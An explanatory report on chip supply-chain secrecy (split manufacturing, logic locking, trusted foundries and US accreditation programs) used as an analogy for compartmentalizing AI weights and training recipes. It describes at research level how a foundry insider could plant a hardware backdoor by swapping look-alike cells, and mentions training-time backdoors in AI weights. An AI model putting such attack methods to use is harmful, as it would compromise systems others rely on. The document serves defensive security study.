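# Split chip manufacturing and design partitioning as models for compartmentalizing AI development

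## Who sees a chip design, and what the equivalent is for an AI model

Split manufacturing makes a computer chip in two factories so that the one with the most advanced equipment never receives the complete design. Chip designers developed this and other protections because most of them own no factory and must give their designs to outside firms. Logic locking adds gates to a circuit so that it works properly only with a secret key. Camouflaging makes gates with different functions look alike to someone who images the chip. A designer can also pay to use a vetted factory and give it the complete design.

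AI developers have a related problem. A large AI model is expensive to train, and the finished product is a set of numbers that a thief can copy. Compartmentalizing AI development would mean dividing the model, or the knowledge of how to make it, so that no single party holds enough to use or rebuild it alone. Direct comparisons between the two fields are rare. Variant's *Towards Dedicated Model Foundries*, an investor's essay, compares chip factories with AI developers, but it is about business models, not secrecy. The comparison on secrecy therefore has to be made by analogy, starting with chips.

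### From specification to finished chip

A chip begins as a specification of what it must do and which ready-made blocks it will contain. The firm that designs the chip (the design house) often buys some of those blocks from other companies. At this point the design house knows the whole plan and each supplier knows its own block.

Engineers then describe the circuit in a hardware language such as Verilog, or write it in something closer to ordinary software and let a tool convert it. Next, logic synthesis turns that description into a netlist, the list of the circuit's logic gates and the connections between them. The software for these steps handles the complete design, and *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) warns that a compromised conversion tool could insert malicious logic before any factory is involved. The gates come from a library of standard cells, small pre-drawn circuits that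 each do one job. *SynFuzz* (2025) notes that the chip factory, or foundry, supplies that library. The foundry therefore knows every part the designer might use, but not yet which ones the designer chose or how they connect.

In the next stage, physical design, software places the gates and routes the wires between them to produce a layout, a file that gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire. After final checks, the design house ordinarily sends the entire layout to the foundry, which uses it to make masks (the stencils for patterning silicon) and then processes the wafers.

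Other facilities, often in other countries, test and package the chips. A tester has the finished chips and the test patterns that the design house provides, which can reveal more than the designer intended. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019) reports a case in which researchers used test patterns to work out the true functions of camouflaged gates. They did this without an oracle, which is security researchers' term for a working chip that an attacker can feed inputs and whose outputs the attacker can use to check guesses.

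The end user gets only a working chip, though a skilled user can take it apart and image it. The chip may then pass to others. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) lists recycling facilities among the likely reverse engineers, and *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) adds the handoffs that occur when someone repairs, refurbishes or reprograms a device. One firm can also fill several of these roles. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, offers masks, chip stacking and packaging as well as fabrication, so a customer who buys the full service lets one company see most of what is visible after the design stage.

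### What a foundry can do with the full layout

Few design houses could bring fabrication back in-house, because it takes capital, equipment and process know-how on a scale that an individual design firm could not replicate, according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026). A foundry spreads those costs over many customers. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its *Company Profile*. The market is also concentrated, so a design house that distrusts its foundry has few alternatives. TSMC held 69.9 percent of the global foundry market in 2025 and Samsung, in second place, held 7.2 percent, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported by Focus Taiwan.

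*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) describes what a dishonest foundry, or one dishonest employee, could do. Piracy is copying a design or a block within it. Overbuilding is making more chips than the customer ordered and selling the surplus on the grey market. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the circuit, and the foundry is well placed to make one because it can extract the netlist from the layout and find where a small change would have the most effect.

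Inspecting the chips when they come back can miss a Trojan. Dorschel and colleagues tested this kind of inspection on previously published electron microscope images of four chips, from an older 90-nanometer process down to 28 nanometers. They compared pairs of standard cells that have the same width but different functions. In every library they found pairs they could not tell apart in the images, typically a gate and its logical inverse, and the problem was worst in the 28-nanometer library. They then swapped such cells to build a backdoor into a processor core called Ibex that gives an attacker higher privileges. One person with access to the files could make the swaps without help from the rest of the factory.

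The result is limited to the images in that dataset, and Dorschel and colleagues did not check whether electrical testing would catch the swaps. They also point out that designers can avoid the look-alike cells with little overhead. But their attacker still had to know which cells to swap, which the protective methods are meant to withhold.

Split manufacturing divides the making of a chip between two foundries, following the order in which the chip is built up from the silicon. The front end of line (FEOL) comes first and needs the most advanced factory. It consists of the transistors and, in split manufacturing, the lowest metal layers. A less advanced factory can then add the back end of line (BEOL), the higher metal layers whose wires complete the connections between transistors. The FEOL foundry has what Knechtel and colleagues call a "sea of largely unconnected gates", and the BEOL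 foundry has wiring without the gates. The FEOL foundry therefore lacks part of the netlist. If it can get the netlist another way, such as from a rogue employee at the design house, the split protects nothing. Perez and Pagliarini write that under this assumption the technique "virtually stops making sense".

The methods protect a design from different parties. The table shows the basic version of each method, as described in the overview by Knechtel and colleagues. "Yes" means that the method aims to protect the design from that party, though attackers have broken many individual schemes.

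| Method | FEOL foundry | BEOL foundry | Test facility | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split manufacturing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Logic locking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camouflaging | No | No | No | Yes |

Most of the "No" entries are there because a method assumes that some party can be trusted. Camouflaging relies on the foundry being honest, because the foundry has to know what each disguised gate does in order to make it. Split manufacturing relies on the end user being honest, because a finished chip contains all the wires and anyone who can buy one can try to trace them. It works best for a chip that nobody has made before and that will never reach the open market. Researchers have combined methods to fill some of the gaps, for example by camouflaging the wiring of a split chip, but this makes manufacturing more complicated.

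### What an AI developer could divide

The main product of AI development is the weights, the learned numbers that, together with the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers), make up a trained model. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organization RAND called them the crown jewels of an AI company because they embody what the company spent on data, algorithms and computing power. Weights are a digital file, so they can be split among different holders, but each piece might still be useful on its own.

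The training recipe consists of the methods, data choices and settings that produce the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines this kind of know-how, drawing on a workshop and interviews with specialists in security and AI. Stolen weights give a thief a capability at once, whereas a stolen recipe is useful only to a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. That thief, however, can keep using the recipe for successive generations of models. Such know-how matters because better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

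A recipe is also much harder to confine than a file. The same recipe can exist in code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads, and some valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the main defense has to be compartmentalization, which limits how many people and machines have the whole recipe. In their invented example, a company's training team has found a recipe that needs far less computing power than rivals' methods. Dr. Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency changes with the mix of training data. With no controls, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. Under a formal system of compartments, someone cleared for the recipe writes her a summary of the data's effect that omits the techniques and settings, and the company logs the transfer.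 At the next level of security, two people must approve the summary, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and a hidden mark in the text identifies its recipient. At the strictest level, Dr. Chen does not know who works on the recipe, and the summary reaches her on a storage device under a two-person rule.

Dr. Chen's position is probably the closest in AI development to the FEOL foundry's, because she can do her part of the work without the information that would let her do the rest. Because the case is hypothetical, it doesn't show how much a capable researcher could infer from a long series of such summaries. Information can also leak in the other direction, since the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

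A developer could also separate data from code, keeping the raw training data with one team and the training software with another, although the software will contain a good part of the training recipe. A separate company often operates the computing hardware already. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described a design for confidential inference (running a model while shielding it and its users' data) in which a cloud provider typically operates the machines. Without such protection, the cloud provider is in much the same position as a foundry that has the full chip layout.

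Apart from the hardware, though, AI development is not usually split between companies. Variant observes that one company normally handles architecture, initial training and later refinement. The chip industry was already divided among many firms for economic reasons when designers began looking for ways to keep secrets within that division, whereas an AI developer would be dividing the work in order to keep secrets.

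### Where the analogy may fail

A chip layout is useless without a factory to manufacture it, whereas copied weights run on any suitable hardware. In this respect the training recipe is a better match for a layout, because both are instructions that only a well-equipped party can carry out. Weights are more like a finished chip that anyone could duplicate for free. Chip designers can concentrate on a small number of foundries, but a developer protecting weights has to consider everyone with enough computing power to run them, a far larger group than those able to train such a model.

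Chips and models also differ in how they are made. People specify a chip's gates and wires, and a wrong one changes what the chip computes. Training produces a model's weights, and a model that has lost some of them may still work, or may recover with more training. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind measured how hard this recovery is. They trained a model, reset one part of it to fresh starting values, and trained it again until it regained its former performance. They defined difficulty as the amount of training the fastest available retraining method needs, divided by the amount originally needed to reach the same performance. A value of 0 would mean that the missing part can be recovered without retraining, and a value of 1 that the surviving part doesn't help.

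For two image classifiers, full recovery took about 40 percent of the compute used in the original training, and partial recovery often took much less. The size of the missing part hardly mattered, while the type and position of the missing layer mattered more. In one test, two versions of the same network differed about tenfold in their number of weights, with no significant difference in difficulty. Agents that had learned to play video games were harder to restore, partly because a damaged agent can no longer generate good experience to learn from. Recovery became much easier when Martic and colleagues let the retraining use stored experience from the intact agent, which suggests that withholding data can add to the protection from withholding weights.

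These models were small by current standards, so the 40 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for present-day language models. It is also an upper limit on what the attacker needs, since a better retraining method might need less. The experiment is more useful as a way to measure how hard a missing piece is to replace, which chip researchers also try to do when they count how many hidden wires an attacker can guess.

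Every method of dividing a chip or a model raises three questions: what each party lacks, how hard it would be for that party to guess the missing piece, rebuild it or manage without it, and how much the division burdens the honest parties. The third can be the hardest to answer. At the strictest of RAND's security levels, researchers cannot work on protected methods from home, face limits on travel and might have to live on site. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed about how heavy such burdens are but disagreed about whether the added security is worth them.

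## Trusted foundries: vetting one manufacturer instead of dividing the design

A trusted foundry is a chip factory that the customer has vetted and trusts with the complete design. The United States has bought chips for weapons and intelligence systems this way since 2004. The customer's protection depends on the people and sites that handle the layout. The main drawback is that the vetted factories have fallen behind commercial ones, so the Defense Department has spent years looking for safe ways to use unvetted factories.

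### From Fort Meade to GlobalFoundries

The government first tried owning a factory. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had a plant at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, and the chipmaker National Semiconductor ran it from 1990. *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab* (Rhea, 1998) described the plant as worth more than $200 million and making chips with features of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 microns (a micron is 1,000 nanometers). It started about 1,000 wafers a month and had about 150 designs in production at once. The NSA had wanted the plant mainly for its own needs, especially old components that commercial firms could not or would not make, but by 1998 it was advertising for other government customers.

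The NSA also planned to upgrade the plant to 0.22 microns by July 2000. A chip factory needs such an upgrade every few years to keep pace with the industry. The expense kept growing until the government shut the plant, according to the trade publication I-Connect007.

By then the government had found a commercial supplier. In 2003 Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips, and the following year the Defense Department and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry Program. Blessing's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) describes a ten-year contract that made IBM the Department's only provider of secure foundry services. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) put the program's own budget at $39 million in fiscal 2009 and about $51 million in 2010, with roughly $36 million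 a year planned after that. This was a research and development budget, so it probably left out much of what individual weapons programs paid for their chips.

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company whose main investor was an arm of the government of the United Arab Emirates. The sale went through in 2015 after a national security review, and the Department moved IBM's contract to a US subsidiary of GlobalFoundries. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes below 12 nanometers. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) warned that the Department was at "very high risk" of losing its only source of certain advanced trusted chips and had no plan for the loss.

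The Department nevertheless stayed with GlobalFoundries. In 2023 it accredited the company's largest US plant, in Malta, New York, and that September it signed a new ten-year contract. Munoz's *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal* put the value at $3.1 billion, of which GlobalFoundries would receive $17.3 million at the start. IBM also kept a role in the program. GovConWire's *DMEA Eyes Trusted Foundry Access III Security Task Order Award to IBM* (2023) described a planned contract, running through fiscal 2033, under which IBM would provide security surveillance and control the maintenance of secure infrastructure for trusted chip production. It would be worth up to $576 million, almost a fifth of the value of the GlobalFoundries contract.

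### How accreditation works

The Defense Department's Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits suppliers, and its Trusted Access Program Office manages the contracts with industry. *Trusted Supplier Program*, a paper by that office, defines trust as confidence that comes from assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. A trusted source has to keep a record of who has held the chips, guard against supply interruptions, prevent tampering, and protect the chips from reverse engineering. Defense Department Instruction 5200.44 requires important military systems to get their custom chips from accredited suppliers.

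The accreditation scheme also covers firms that design chips, make masks, and package or test finished parts. By September 2023 it included 83 suppliers, 16 of them foundries, according to *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023) from the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group. Accredited suppliers helped present the material, and they described a chain of custody in which a supplier logs materials and staff and keeps both under line-of-sight monitoring.

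Category 1A is the strictest grade. An industry working group explained in NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017) that a factory essentially needs a government clearance to do secret work, which excludes most foreign factories. The group added that the program's requirements had also put off some US factories. The grade measures only security, so a factory doesn't need advanced technology to earn it. For example, Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia receives DoD 'trusted foundry' accreditation* announced Category 1A status for a process with 350-nanometer features, which Sandia used to make small numbers of radiation-resistant chips.

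The Trusted Access Program Office explains in *Foundry Flow* that customers can share a wafer, which keeps small orders affordable. The foundry returns prototype chips without testing whether they work.

Staff at a foundry adjust the layout to compensate for distortions in printing, convert it into a file that drives the mask-making machine, and later photograph the masks to inspect them. The NDIA working group pointed out that someone in an ordinary foundry could extract the design at any of these steps, because software can turn a mask file or a photograph back into a layout. An accredited foundry applies security procedures to the data throughout. Vetting only the mask maker would leave a large gap, because someone in an unvetted foundry could image the wafers, which also contain the design.

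### One supplier and an older process

The program has long trailed the commercial industry. In 2017 its most advanced process was GlobalFoundries' 32-nanometer line, while commercial factories offered 16 and 14 nanometers. The other accredited foundries offered nothing smaller than 90 nanometers, which Intel and others had introduced more than ten years earlier. The Malta plant brought the program's smallest process down to 12 nanometers. In Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries*, the DMEA's director called it the most advanced process available from an accredited supplier for custom chips.

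TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometer chips in late 2025. These names no longer correspond to a measured dimension, but they mark successive generations. Several generations separate GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process from TSMC's 2-nanometer one, and GlobalFoundries has not tried to close the gap. The company describes in *From Fab to the Field* how it is expanding what its accredited plants offer for radar, satellite communications and low-power sensors, partly with 40- and 45-nanometer processes. Many military chips do not need the newest process, although GlobalFoundries has an obvious interest in saying so.

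Cost and small orders account for much of the lag. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor, told Congress that a leading factory costs several billion dollars to build and can cost several billion more each year to operate. The GlobalFoundries contract averages $310 million a year. The whole government accounts for about 2 percent of semiconductor demand, according to industry figures that NDIA presented. Military customers also want small batches of unusual parts over decades, whereas chipmakers make money on large volumes and soon drop old products. The US National Academies concluded in 2024 that neither the Department nor its contractors could maintain a dedicated state-of-the-art factory, and that leading chip firms sometimes avoid defense business.

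Mak was most critical of the dependence on one company. The Department's strategy aimed to keep malicious content out of chips and protect secrets, but it did not address what would happen if IBM left. By August 2014 the program had accredited 63 other suppliers, 15 of which could fabricate chips, but industry officials told the GAO that contractors rarely used these suppliers because they lacked IBM's technology. When IBM sold its factories, the Department had no near-term alternative. The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, had called for urgent action on chip supply ten years earlier.

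A rule that requires trusted suppliers is also hard to enforce when those suppliers cannot make the chip. Blessing found that the Department often waived the requirement because of cost or schedule, which let many contractors get around it. A contractor with a waiver can send its complete layout to an unvetted factory, which is the risk the program was meant to prevent.

Even at an accredited factory, one dishonest employee could insert a backdoor like the one Dorschel and colleagues built. Clearances and monitoring make such a person less likely to be hired and more likely to be caught, but some staff must handle the whole design for the factory to operate.

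### Checking the chip instead of vetting the factory

In May 2020 the Defense Department's director of research and engineering for modernization told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. The director proposed a "zero trust" approach, in which the Department would assume nothing it bought was safe and validate everything before use. Officials then began to develop a method they called quantifiable assurance, which the DoD Office of Inspector General describes in its *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022).

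Under this method, a weapons program first estimates the threats to its chip and how much each countermeasure would reduce them. It then writes a plan that specifies which countermeasures to use and justifies the remaining risk. Finally, evaluators check the analysis and the plan for errors and omissions. The factory can be commercial if the evidence about the chip is good enough.

The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had pursued a similar idea in its TRUST program, which developed ways to test chips from untrusted factories. According to DARPA's *TRUST*, the agency judged a test by how likely it was to detect a changed chip and how likely it was to wrongly reject a good one. It needed both measures because a test that rejected every chip would catch every Trojan but be useless. DARPA treated any change to the circuit as something to detect, so engineers did not have to know in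 advance what a Trojan would look like. In each of three one-year phases, it raised the required detection rate, lowered the permitted false-alarm rate, and gave the teams more transistors to check in less time.

One such test is to strip a few finished chips layer by layer, image each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the original layout. The NDIA working group estimated in 2017 that this cost $100,000 to $500,000, depending on the chip, and suggested doing it once for each batch of wafers. A sensitive program could often justify that expense. But the test destroys the chips it examines, so the customer has to assume that the rest of the batch is the same. It could also miss cells that had been swapped for look-alikes.

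Supporters of measured assurance argue mainly that the Department needs access to commercial factories. In Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023), a panel said commercial chips were essential for getting parts that were both affordable and powerful enough. Measured assurance also covers a chip's whole life, including the design software and purchased blocks that an accredited factory does not control. The NDIA working group observed that designers increasingly put their sensitive algorithms in software, so for many chips tampering is a greater concern than theft of the circuit. The group included defense contractors and chip companies that stood to gain from wider access, though it also judged several of the new methods unready.

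The objections came partly from within the Department. The office in charge of new chip security standards missed the deadline of January 1, 2021, that Congress had set. In April 2021 the NSA declined to help lead the effort because it could not expand its capacity in time. A year later the deputy under secretary for research and engineering told the DoD Office of Inspector General that nobody could plan a transition to the new method until someone had proved that it gave enough protection. Its effects on cost, schedule and performance were also unknown. The deputy under secretary disputed the suggestion that the trusted foundry model was ineffective, and the inspectors replied that they had not assessed the effectiveness of either approach.

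Measured assurance has a more basic limitation when the aim is secrecy. Inspecting a chip can reveal changes to it, but not whether someone at the factory kept a copy of the design. The NDIA working group concluded that chips whose logic must stay confidential still have to be made at a trusted foundry. Victoria Coleman, then the US Air Force's chief scientist, made a similar distinction in Aviation Today, saying that measured assurance protects better against tampering, while the trusted foundry protects classified information during manufacturing.

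### The program in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Defense now uses both approaches. *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) tells its branches to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. Otherwise, they may rely on "evidence-based assurance", a reasoned case, supported by data, that the risks are under control. The evidence can include test results, the chip's own security features, precautions against counterfeits, and the use of an accredited supplier. Senior officials can also approve other methods based on risk, and Blessing sees this discretion as another way around the requirements.

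On August 25, 2026, the NSA and the Department's hardware assurance laboratories published more detailed guidance. According to Rambus, which sells chip security technology, the guidance still requires accredited suppliers unless a program obtains a waiver, and it recommends further checks wherever part of the work takes place outside accredited firms. The first volume covers chips whose failure would reduce a US capability without removing anything essential, and two more volumes are due. The guidance mostly leaves confidentiality to other security rules, so a customer that follows it could still lose its design to a factory that copies the layout.

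For the newest processes, the Department has turned to Intel. In 2021 it chose Intel for RAMP-C, a program that let defense contractors design and make prototypes using commercial processes. In 2024 it awarded Intel $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a program to create production capacity for the advanced chips the military needs (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*). ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Foundry Wraps Up RAMP-C, Turns to Secure Enclave for Defense Chips* reported in July 2026 that RAMP-C had ended after contractors made prototypes on Intel's 18A process, which is roughly the same generation as TSMC's 2-nanometer process. Intel presents Secure Enclave as the next step, moving from prototypes to volume production.

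If Intel delivers those volumes, the military will have a domestic source close to the commercial frontier, but it will again depend on one company. Blessing wrote in November 2025 that Intel's long-term commitment to 18A and the commercial future of its factories were uncertain. A chip designed for one process cannot simply move to another, so he recommended that the Department and its contractors plan alternatives in case Intel phases 18A out. The Department had no such plan when GlobalFoundries made its decision in 2018.

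### A single vetted AI laboratory

The AI counterpart would be a laboratory or data center that holds the weights, training recipe and data together, and protects them by guarding the site and vetting the staff. The leading AI companies already do most of the work in-house. They differ from a trusted foundry mainly in that no equivalent of the DMEA sets requirements for them and accredits them.

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights offers a scale for such a site. It has five security levels, and each describes the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

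| Level | Attackers a developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Several of RAND's recommendations resemble the rules of a trusted foundry. RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who can access them. Its highest security level calls for completely isolated networks, and RAND expected a company to need help from national security agencies to reach that level.

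Developers have since adopted some of these measures. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced security controls that require two people to authorize access to the weights and that limit how fast data can leave the systems storing them. Because the weights are a large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, which gives the company a better chance of noticing. Anthropic designed these controls mainly to protect against non-state attackers. Two months later the US government's AI Action Plan proposed technical standards for high-security data centers that would serve the military and intelligence agencies. Such standards could become the basis for accrediting AI sites, much as the DMEA's criteria are for chip suppliers.

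Whether a vetted AI laboratory would fall behind its competitors depends on who pays for it. A government laboratory built for secrecy could repeat the history of Fort Meade, with only a few customers to pay for equipment that soon needs replacing. A commercial developer that secures its existing operation has a better chance of keeping up, because its ordinary revenue pays for the next generation of equipment. It can also buy the same processors as its rivals, whereas a chip factory cannot buy a competitor's manufacturing process. But it would do research more slowly with isolated networks and restrictions on staff, and it could change its plans for commercial reasons, as GlobalFoundries did.

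There is almost no such lag with finished weights. Moving a chip to a different factory can mean redesigning it, but a government that wants a current model in a secure facility can copy the weights there as soon as the developer agrees. But the developer probably still has the same weights in the data centers where it serves paying customers. A thief needs only one copy and will look for the least protected one, so vetting a single site keeps the weights secret only if every other site that holds them is equally secure.

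Measured assurance carries over to AI only in part. A developer can detect any later change to its weights by computing a digital fingerprint of the file and comparing it with an earlier one. This is easier than taking a chip apart, and it would catch tampering by a data center that only stores or runs the model. It would not catch a backdoor planted during training, because there is no equivalent of a chip layout to show what the weights should have been. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show whether anyone has copied the file. A developer concerned mainly about theft can either trust the whole site or make sure that no one there has a complete copy.

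## Splitting fabrication between two foundries

In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and lowest wires (the FEOL), and a trusted one adds the upper wires (the BEOL). The designer still has to trust one factory, but that factory can have older and cheaper equipment. Research teams have made working chips this way since the early 2010s, although there is little sign that anyone has used it for volume production.

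### Cutting one layout in two

A chip's wires lie above its transistors in a stack of metal layers, which engineers number from the bottom as M1, M2 and so on. Vertical connectors called vias join each layer to the next, with V1 joining M1 to M2. The wires become wider and more widely spaced toward the top. In one 45-nanometer process, the wires on M1 repeat every 130 nanometers and those on the top two layers every 1,600. A factory that cannot make the transistors can therefore still make the upper wiring.

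Perez and Pagliarini describe a process with roughly these steps:

1. The design house draws one complete layout, using a combined set of design rules that covers both foundries.
2. It cuts the layout at the split layer, the metal layer at which one foundry stops and the other begins, and prepares separate files for the two foundries.
3. The advanced foundry makes the transistors and the metal layers up to the split.
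4. The unfinished wafers travel to the trusted foundry, which lines up its own layers with the existing ones by electrical, mechanical or optical methods.
5. The trusted foundry adds the remaining vias and wires, and the wafers go on to testing and packaging.

Knechtel and colleagues point out that the only new step in the supply chain is preparing the FEOL wafers and shipping them to the second factory. By then most of the work is complete. In *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, a presentation for IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organization, Polla (2011) gave the number of masks as 15 to 25 for the FEOL and one to eight for the BEOL.

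The cut has to fall on a metal layer because of how factories make copper wiring. In the usual method, dual damascene, the factory etches the holes for the vias and the trenches for the wires above them, then fills both with metal in a single step. The same factory therefore has to make both V1 and M2, so the FEOL ends in wires with open ends. According to *Concerted Wire Lifting* (2018), the second foundry attaches its vias at these open ends. The first foundry can therefore see which wires continue upward, but not where they go.

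The trusted foundry's vias also have to fit on the untrusted foundry's wires. A via needs a margin of metal around it, called the enclosure, in case the layers do not line up perfectly. The basic compatibility rule is:

*untrusted foundry's minimum metal width ≥ trusted foundry's via width + 2 × trusted foundry's minimum enclosure*

Suppose the trusted foundry makes vias 100 nanometers wide and requires 20 nanometers of metal on each side. The wires underneath must be at least 140 nanometers wide. An untrusted process whose narrowest wires are 150 nanometers passes the test, but one whose narrowest wires are 90 nanometers fails because the via would be wider than the wire. The designer could widen each wire where a via lands, but fewer wires would then fit in the same space.

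In modern processes this rule is necessary but not sufficient, because the required margin can also depend on how many sides of the via the metal surrounds and on the shape of the wire's end. Perez and Pagliarini explain that two processes are compatible in principle if a single via shape satisfies both sets of rules. In practice, the routing software needs several shapes to choose from, or the chip becomes larger and slower. If the two processes differ too much, the software may be unable to route the wires.

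### Choosing the split layer

A cut just above M1 hides almost all the connections between gates, but a higher cut exposes many of them because the software routes short connections on the lower layers. Perez and Pagliarini give figures for two encryption circuits. In the smaller circuit, only 127 of 1,799 connections use M4 or higher, so a cut after M3 would hide about 7 percent of them. In the larger one, 1,343 of 49,951 connections do, so the same cut would hide less than 3 percent. *Concerted Wire Lifting* tested cuts from M10 down to M1 and found that attackers did much better against the higher ones.

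Cost pushes the designer toward a higher cut, because a low cut leaves the trusted foundry with more layers to make, including the finest and most difficult wires. Polla noted that the first metal layer has the same spacing as the most advanced features of the process, the middle layers about 1.5 times that spacing, and the top layers at least twice. The factory that makes the first BEOL layers therefore has to be as capable as the FEOL factory, which removes much of the reason for splitting the work. A trusted foundry several generations behind would have to take over higher in the stack, which leaves less of the design to hide.

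A low cut can also go through blocks that the designer did not draw. Ordinary logic cells typically use two metal layers and memory blocks use four or five, so a cut below those levels means redesigning them. For some purchased blocks, the customer receives only an outline and the foundry inserts the real layout later, so the customer cannot divide it. Perez and Pagliarini doubted that vendors would start selling blocks in split form soon.

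Researchers have also considered the reverse, with a trusted foundry making the FEOL and an untrusted one adding the wires. Knechtel and colleagues question its practical value, since the customer would need a trusted foundry for the most expensive part of the process.

### The IARPA program

The idea of splitting fabrication between foundries is older than the program that made it known. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) cites a patent application on the method from May 2004. Around 2006, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed it to DARPA in a white paper. IARPA then adopted it for its Trusted Integrated Chips program, which launched in 2011, when IBM was still the Defense Department's main source of advanced trusted chips.

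Polla, who presented the plan to potential contractors that July, said that US policy was not keeping up with the foreign foundries that had come to dominate production. The intelligence agencies wanted the performance of those foundries without disclosing their own designs, and they wanted "near 100% assurance" that the chips contained no malicious circuits. Polla expected splitting to help with both. US engineers would be adding the wires, so if the foreign foundry added a malicious circuit, they would either detect it or leave it without power.

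That reasoning works best against circuitry that the design does not call for. A foundry could instead swap a legitimate gate for a look-alike, as Dorschel and colleagues did in their simulated backdoor. The trusted foundry would then connect the look-alike to power along with the other gates.

Polla also described a more extreme version in which the foreign foundry makes a uniform array of transistors and the US foundry's wiring turns it into a particular circuit. Such an array would reveal nothing about the design, and inspectors could check its regular pattern more easily. But he warned that this approach would considerably reduce the design's quality. He proposed that researchers study a middle ground, with patterns slightly more generic than usual and gates that are harder to identify.

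IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* lists seven main contractors: Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Stanford, the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, LGS Innovations, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon Vision Systems. Sandia National Laboratories coordinated the work of the two foundries. IARPA (2011) offered the teams space on shared wafers through a service called MOSIS.

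By October 2013, six teams had designed chips for the first run, according to Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7*. GlobalFoundries made the FEOL, and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, made the wiring. Each team then added its own specialized layer, such as Raytheon's image sensor, Northrop Grumman's high-frequency radio circuits, and Stanford's new type of memory. The program therefore also let teams combine advanced silicon with components that commercial foundries did not offer.

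IARPA originally planned to start at 130 nanometers and reach 22 nanometers in about four years. In March 2016, program manager Carl McCants told a workshop that the teams had worked at 130 and then 65 nanometers and had moved on to 28, according to the National Academies' summary, *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016). In the last phase, IARPA intended to combine a 28-nanometer FEOL with a 45-nanometer BEOL. Pairing different generations is central to the case for split manufacturing, because the trusted factory is supposed to be the less advanced one. Yet the program left this pairing until the last phase, and the gap between the two processes was small.

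### Results from the test chips

In *Building trusted ICs using split fabrication* (2014), Vaidyanathan, Das and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon tested the most demanding cut, just after M1. They made 130-nanometer test chips and reported that splitting them had a negligible effect on speed and area compared with making the whole chip at the offshore foundry. They also concluded that a cut at this level was secure.

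A second Carnegie Mellon study, which Perez and Pagliarini describe in detail, compared split chips with versions that GlobalFoundries made entirely in Singapore. One design was a small memory for image processing. The team measured ten chips and found that the split version took up 75 percent of the area of the conventional one and used 88 percent of the power, at the same clock speed. These savings came from a more efficient memory layout that the team used only in the split version. The other design, a 15-bit digital-to-analog converter, gave a fairer comparison. The team reported that the differences between its split and conventional versions were within measurement error.

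Cornell's team had a split version of an asynchronous field-programmable gate array (FPGA) made at 65 nanometers. The user configures an FPGA's logic after manufacture, and the parts of an asynchronous chip signal to each other when they are ready instead of following a shared clock. An FPGA is a good test of whether two factories can make a complicated chip together, but a weaker test of secrecy, because the layout does not contain the customer's own logic.

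Reviewing both universities' work, Perez and Pagliarini put the share of faulty chips at about zero and the performance loss from splitting alone at about 5 percent. Cornell researchers later simulated ways of disguising the FEOL, and these made a simple adding circuit 55 to 65 percent larger.

The fault rate comes from small research runs, so it is not a reliable guide to production yield. If ten out of ten chips work, for instance, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Perez and Pagliarini similarly note that nobody can measure the yield of mass-produced split chips because nobody has mass-produced them. They also found that only a small share of the published techniques for attacking or protecting split chips had been tried on real silicon.

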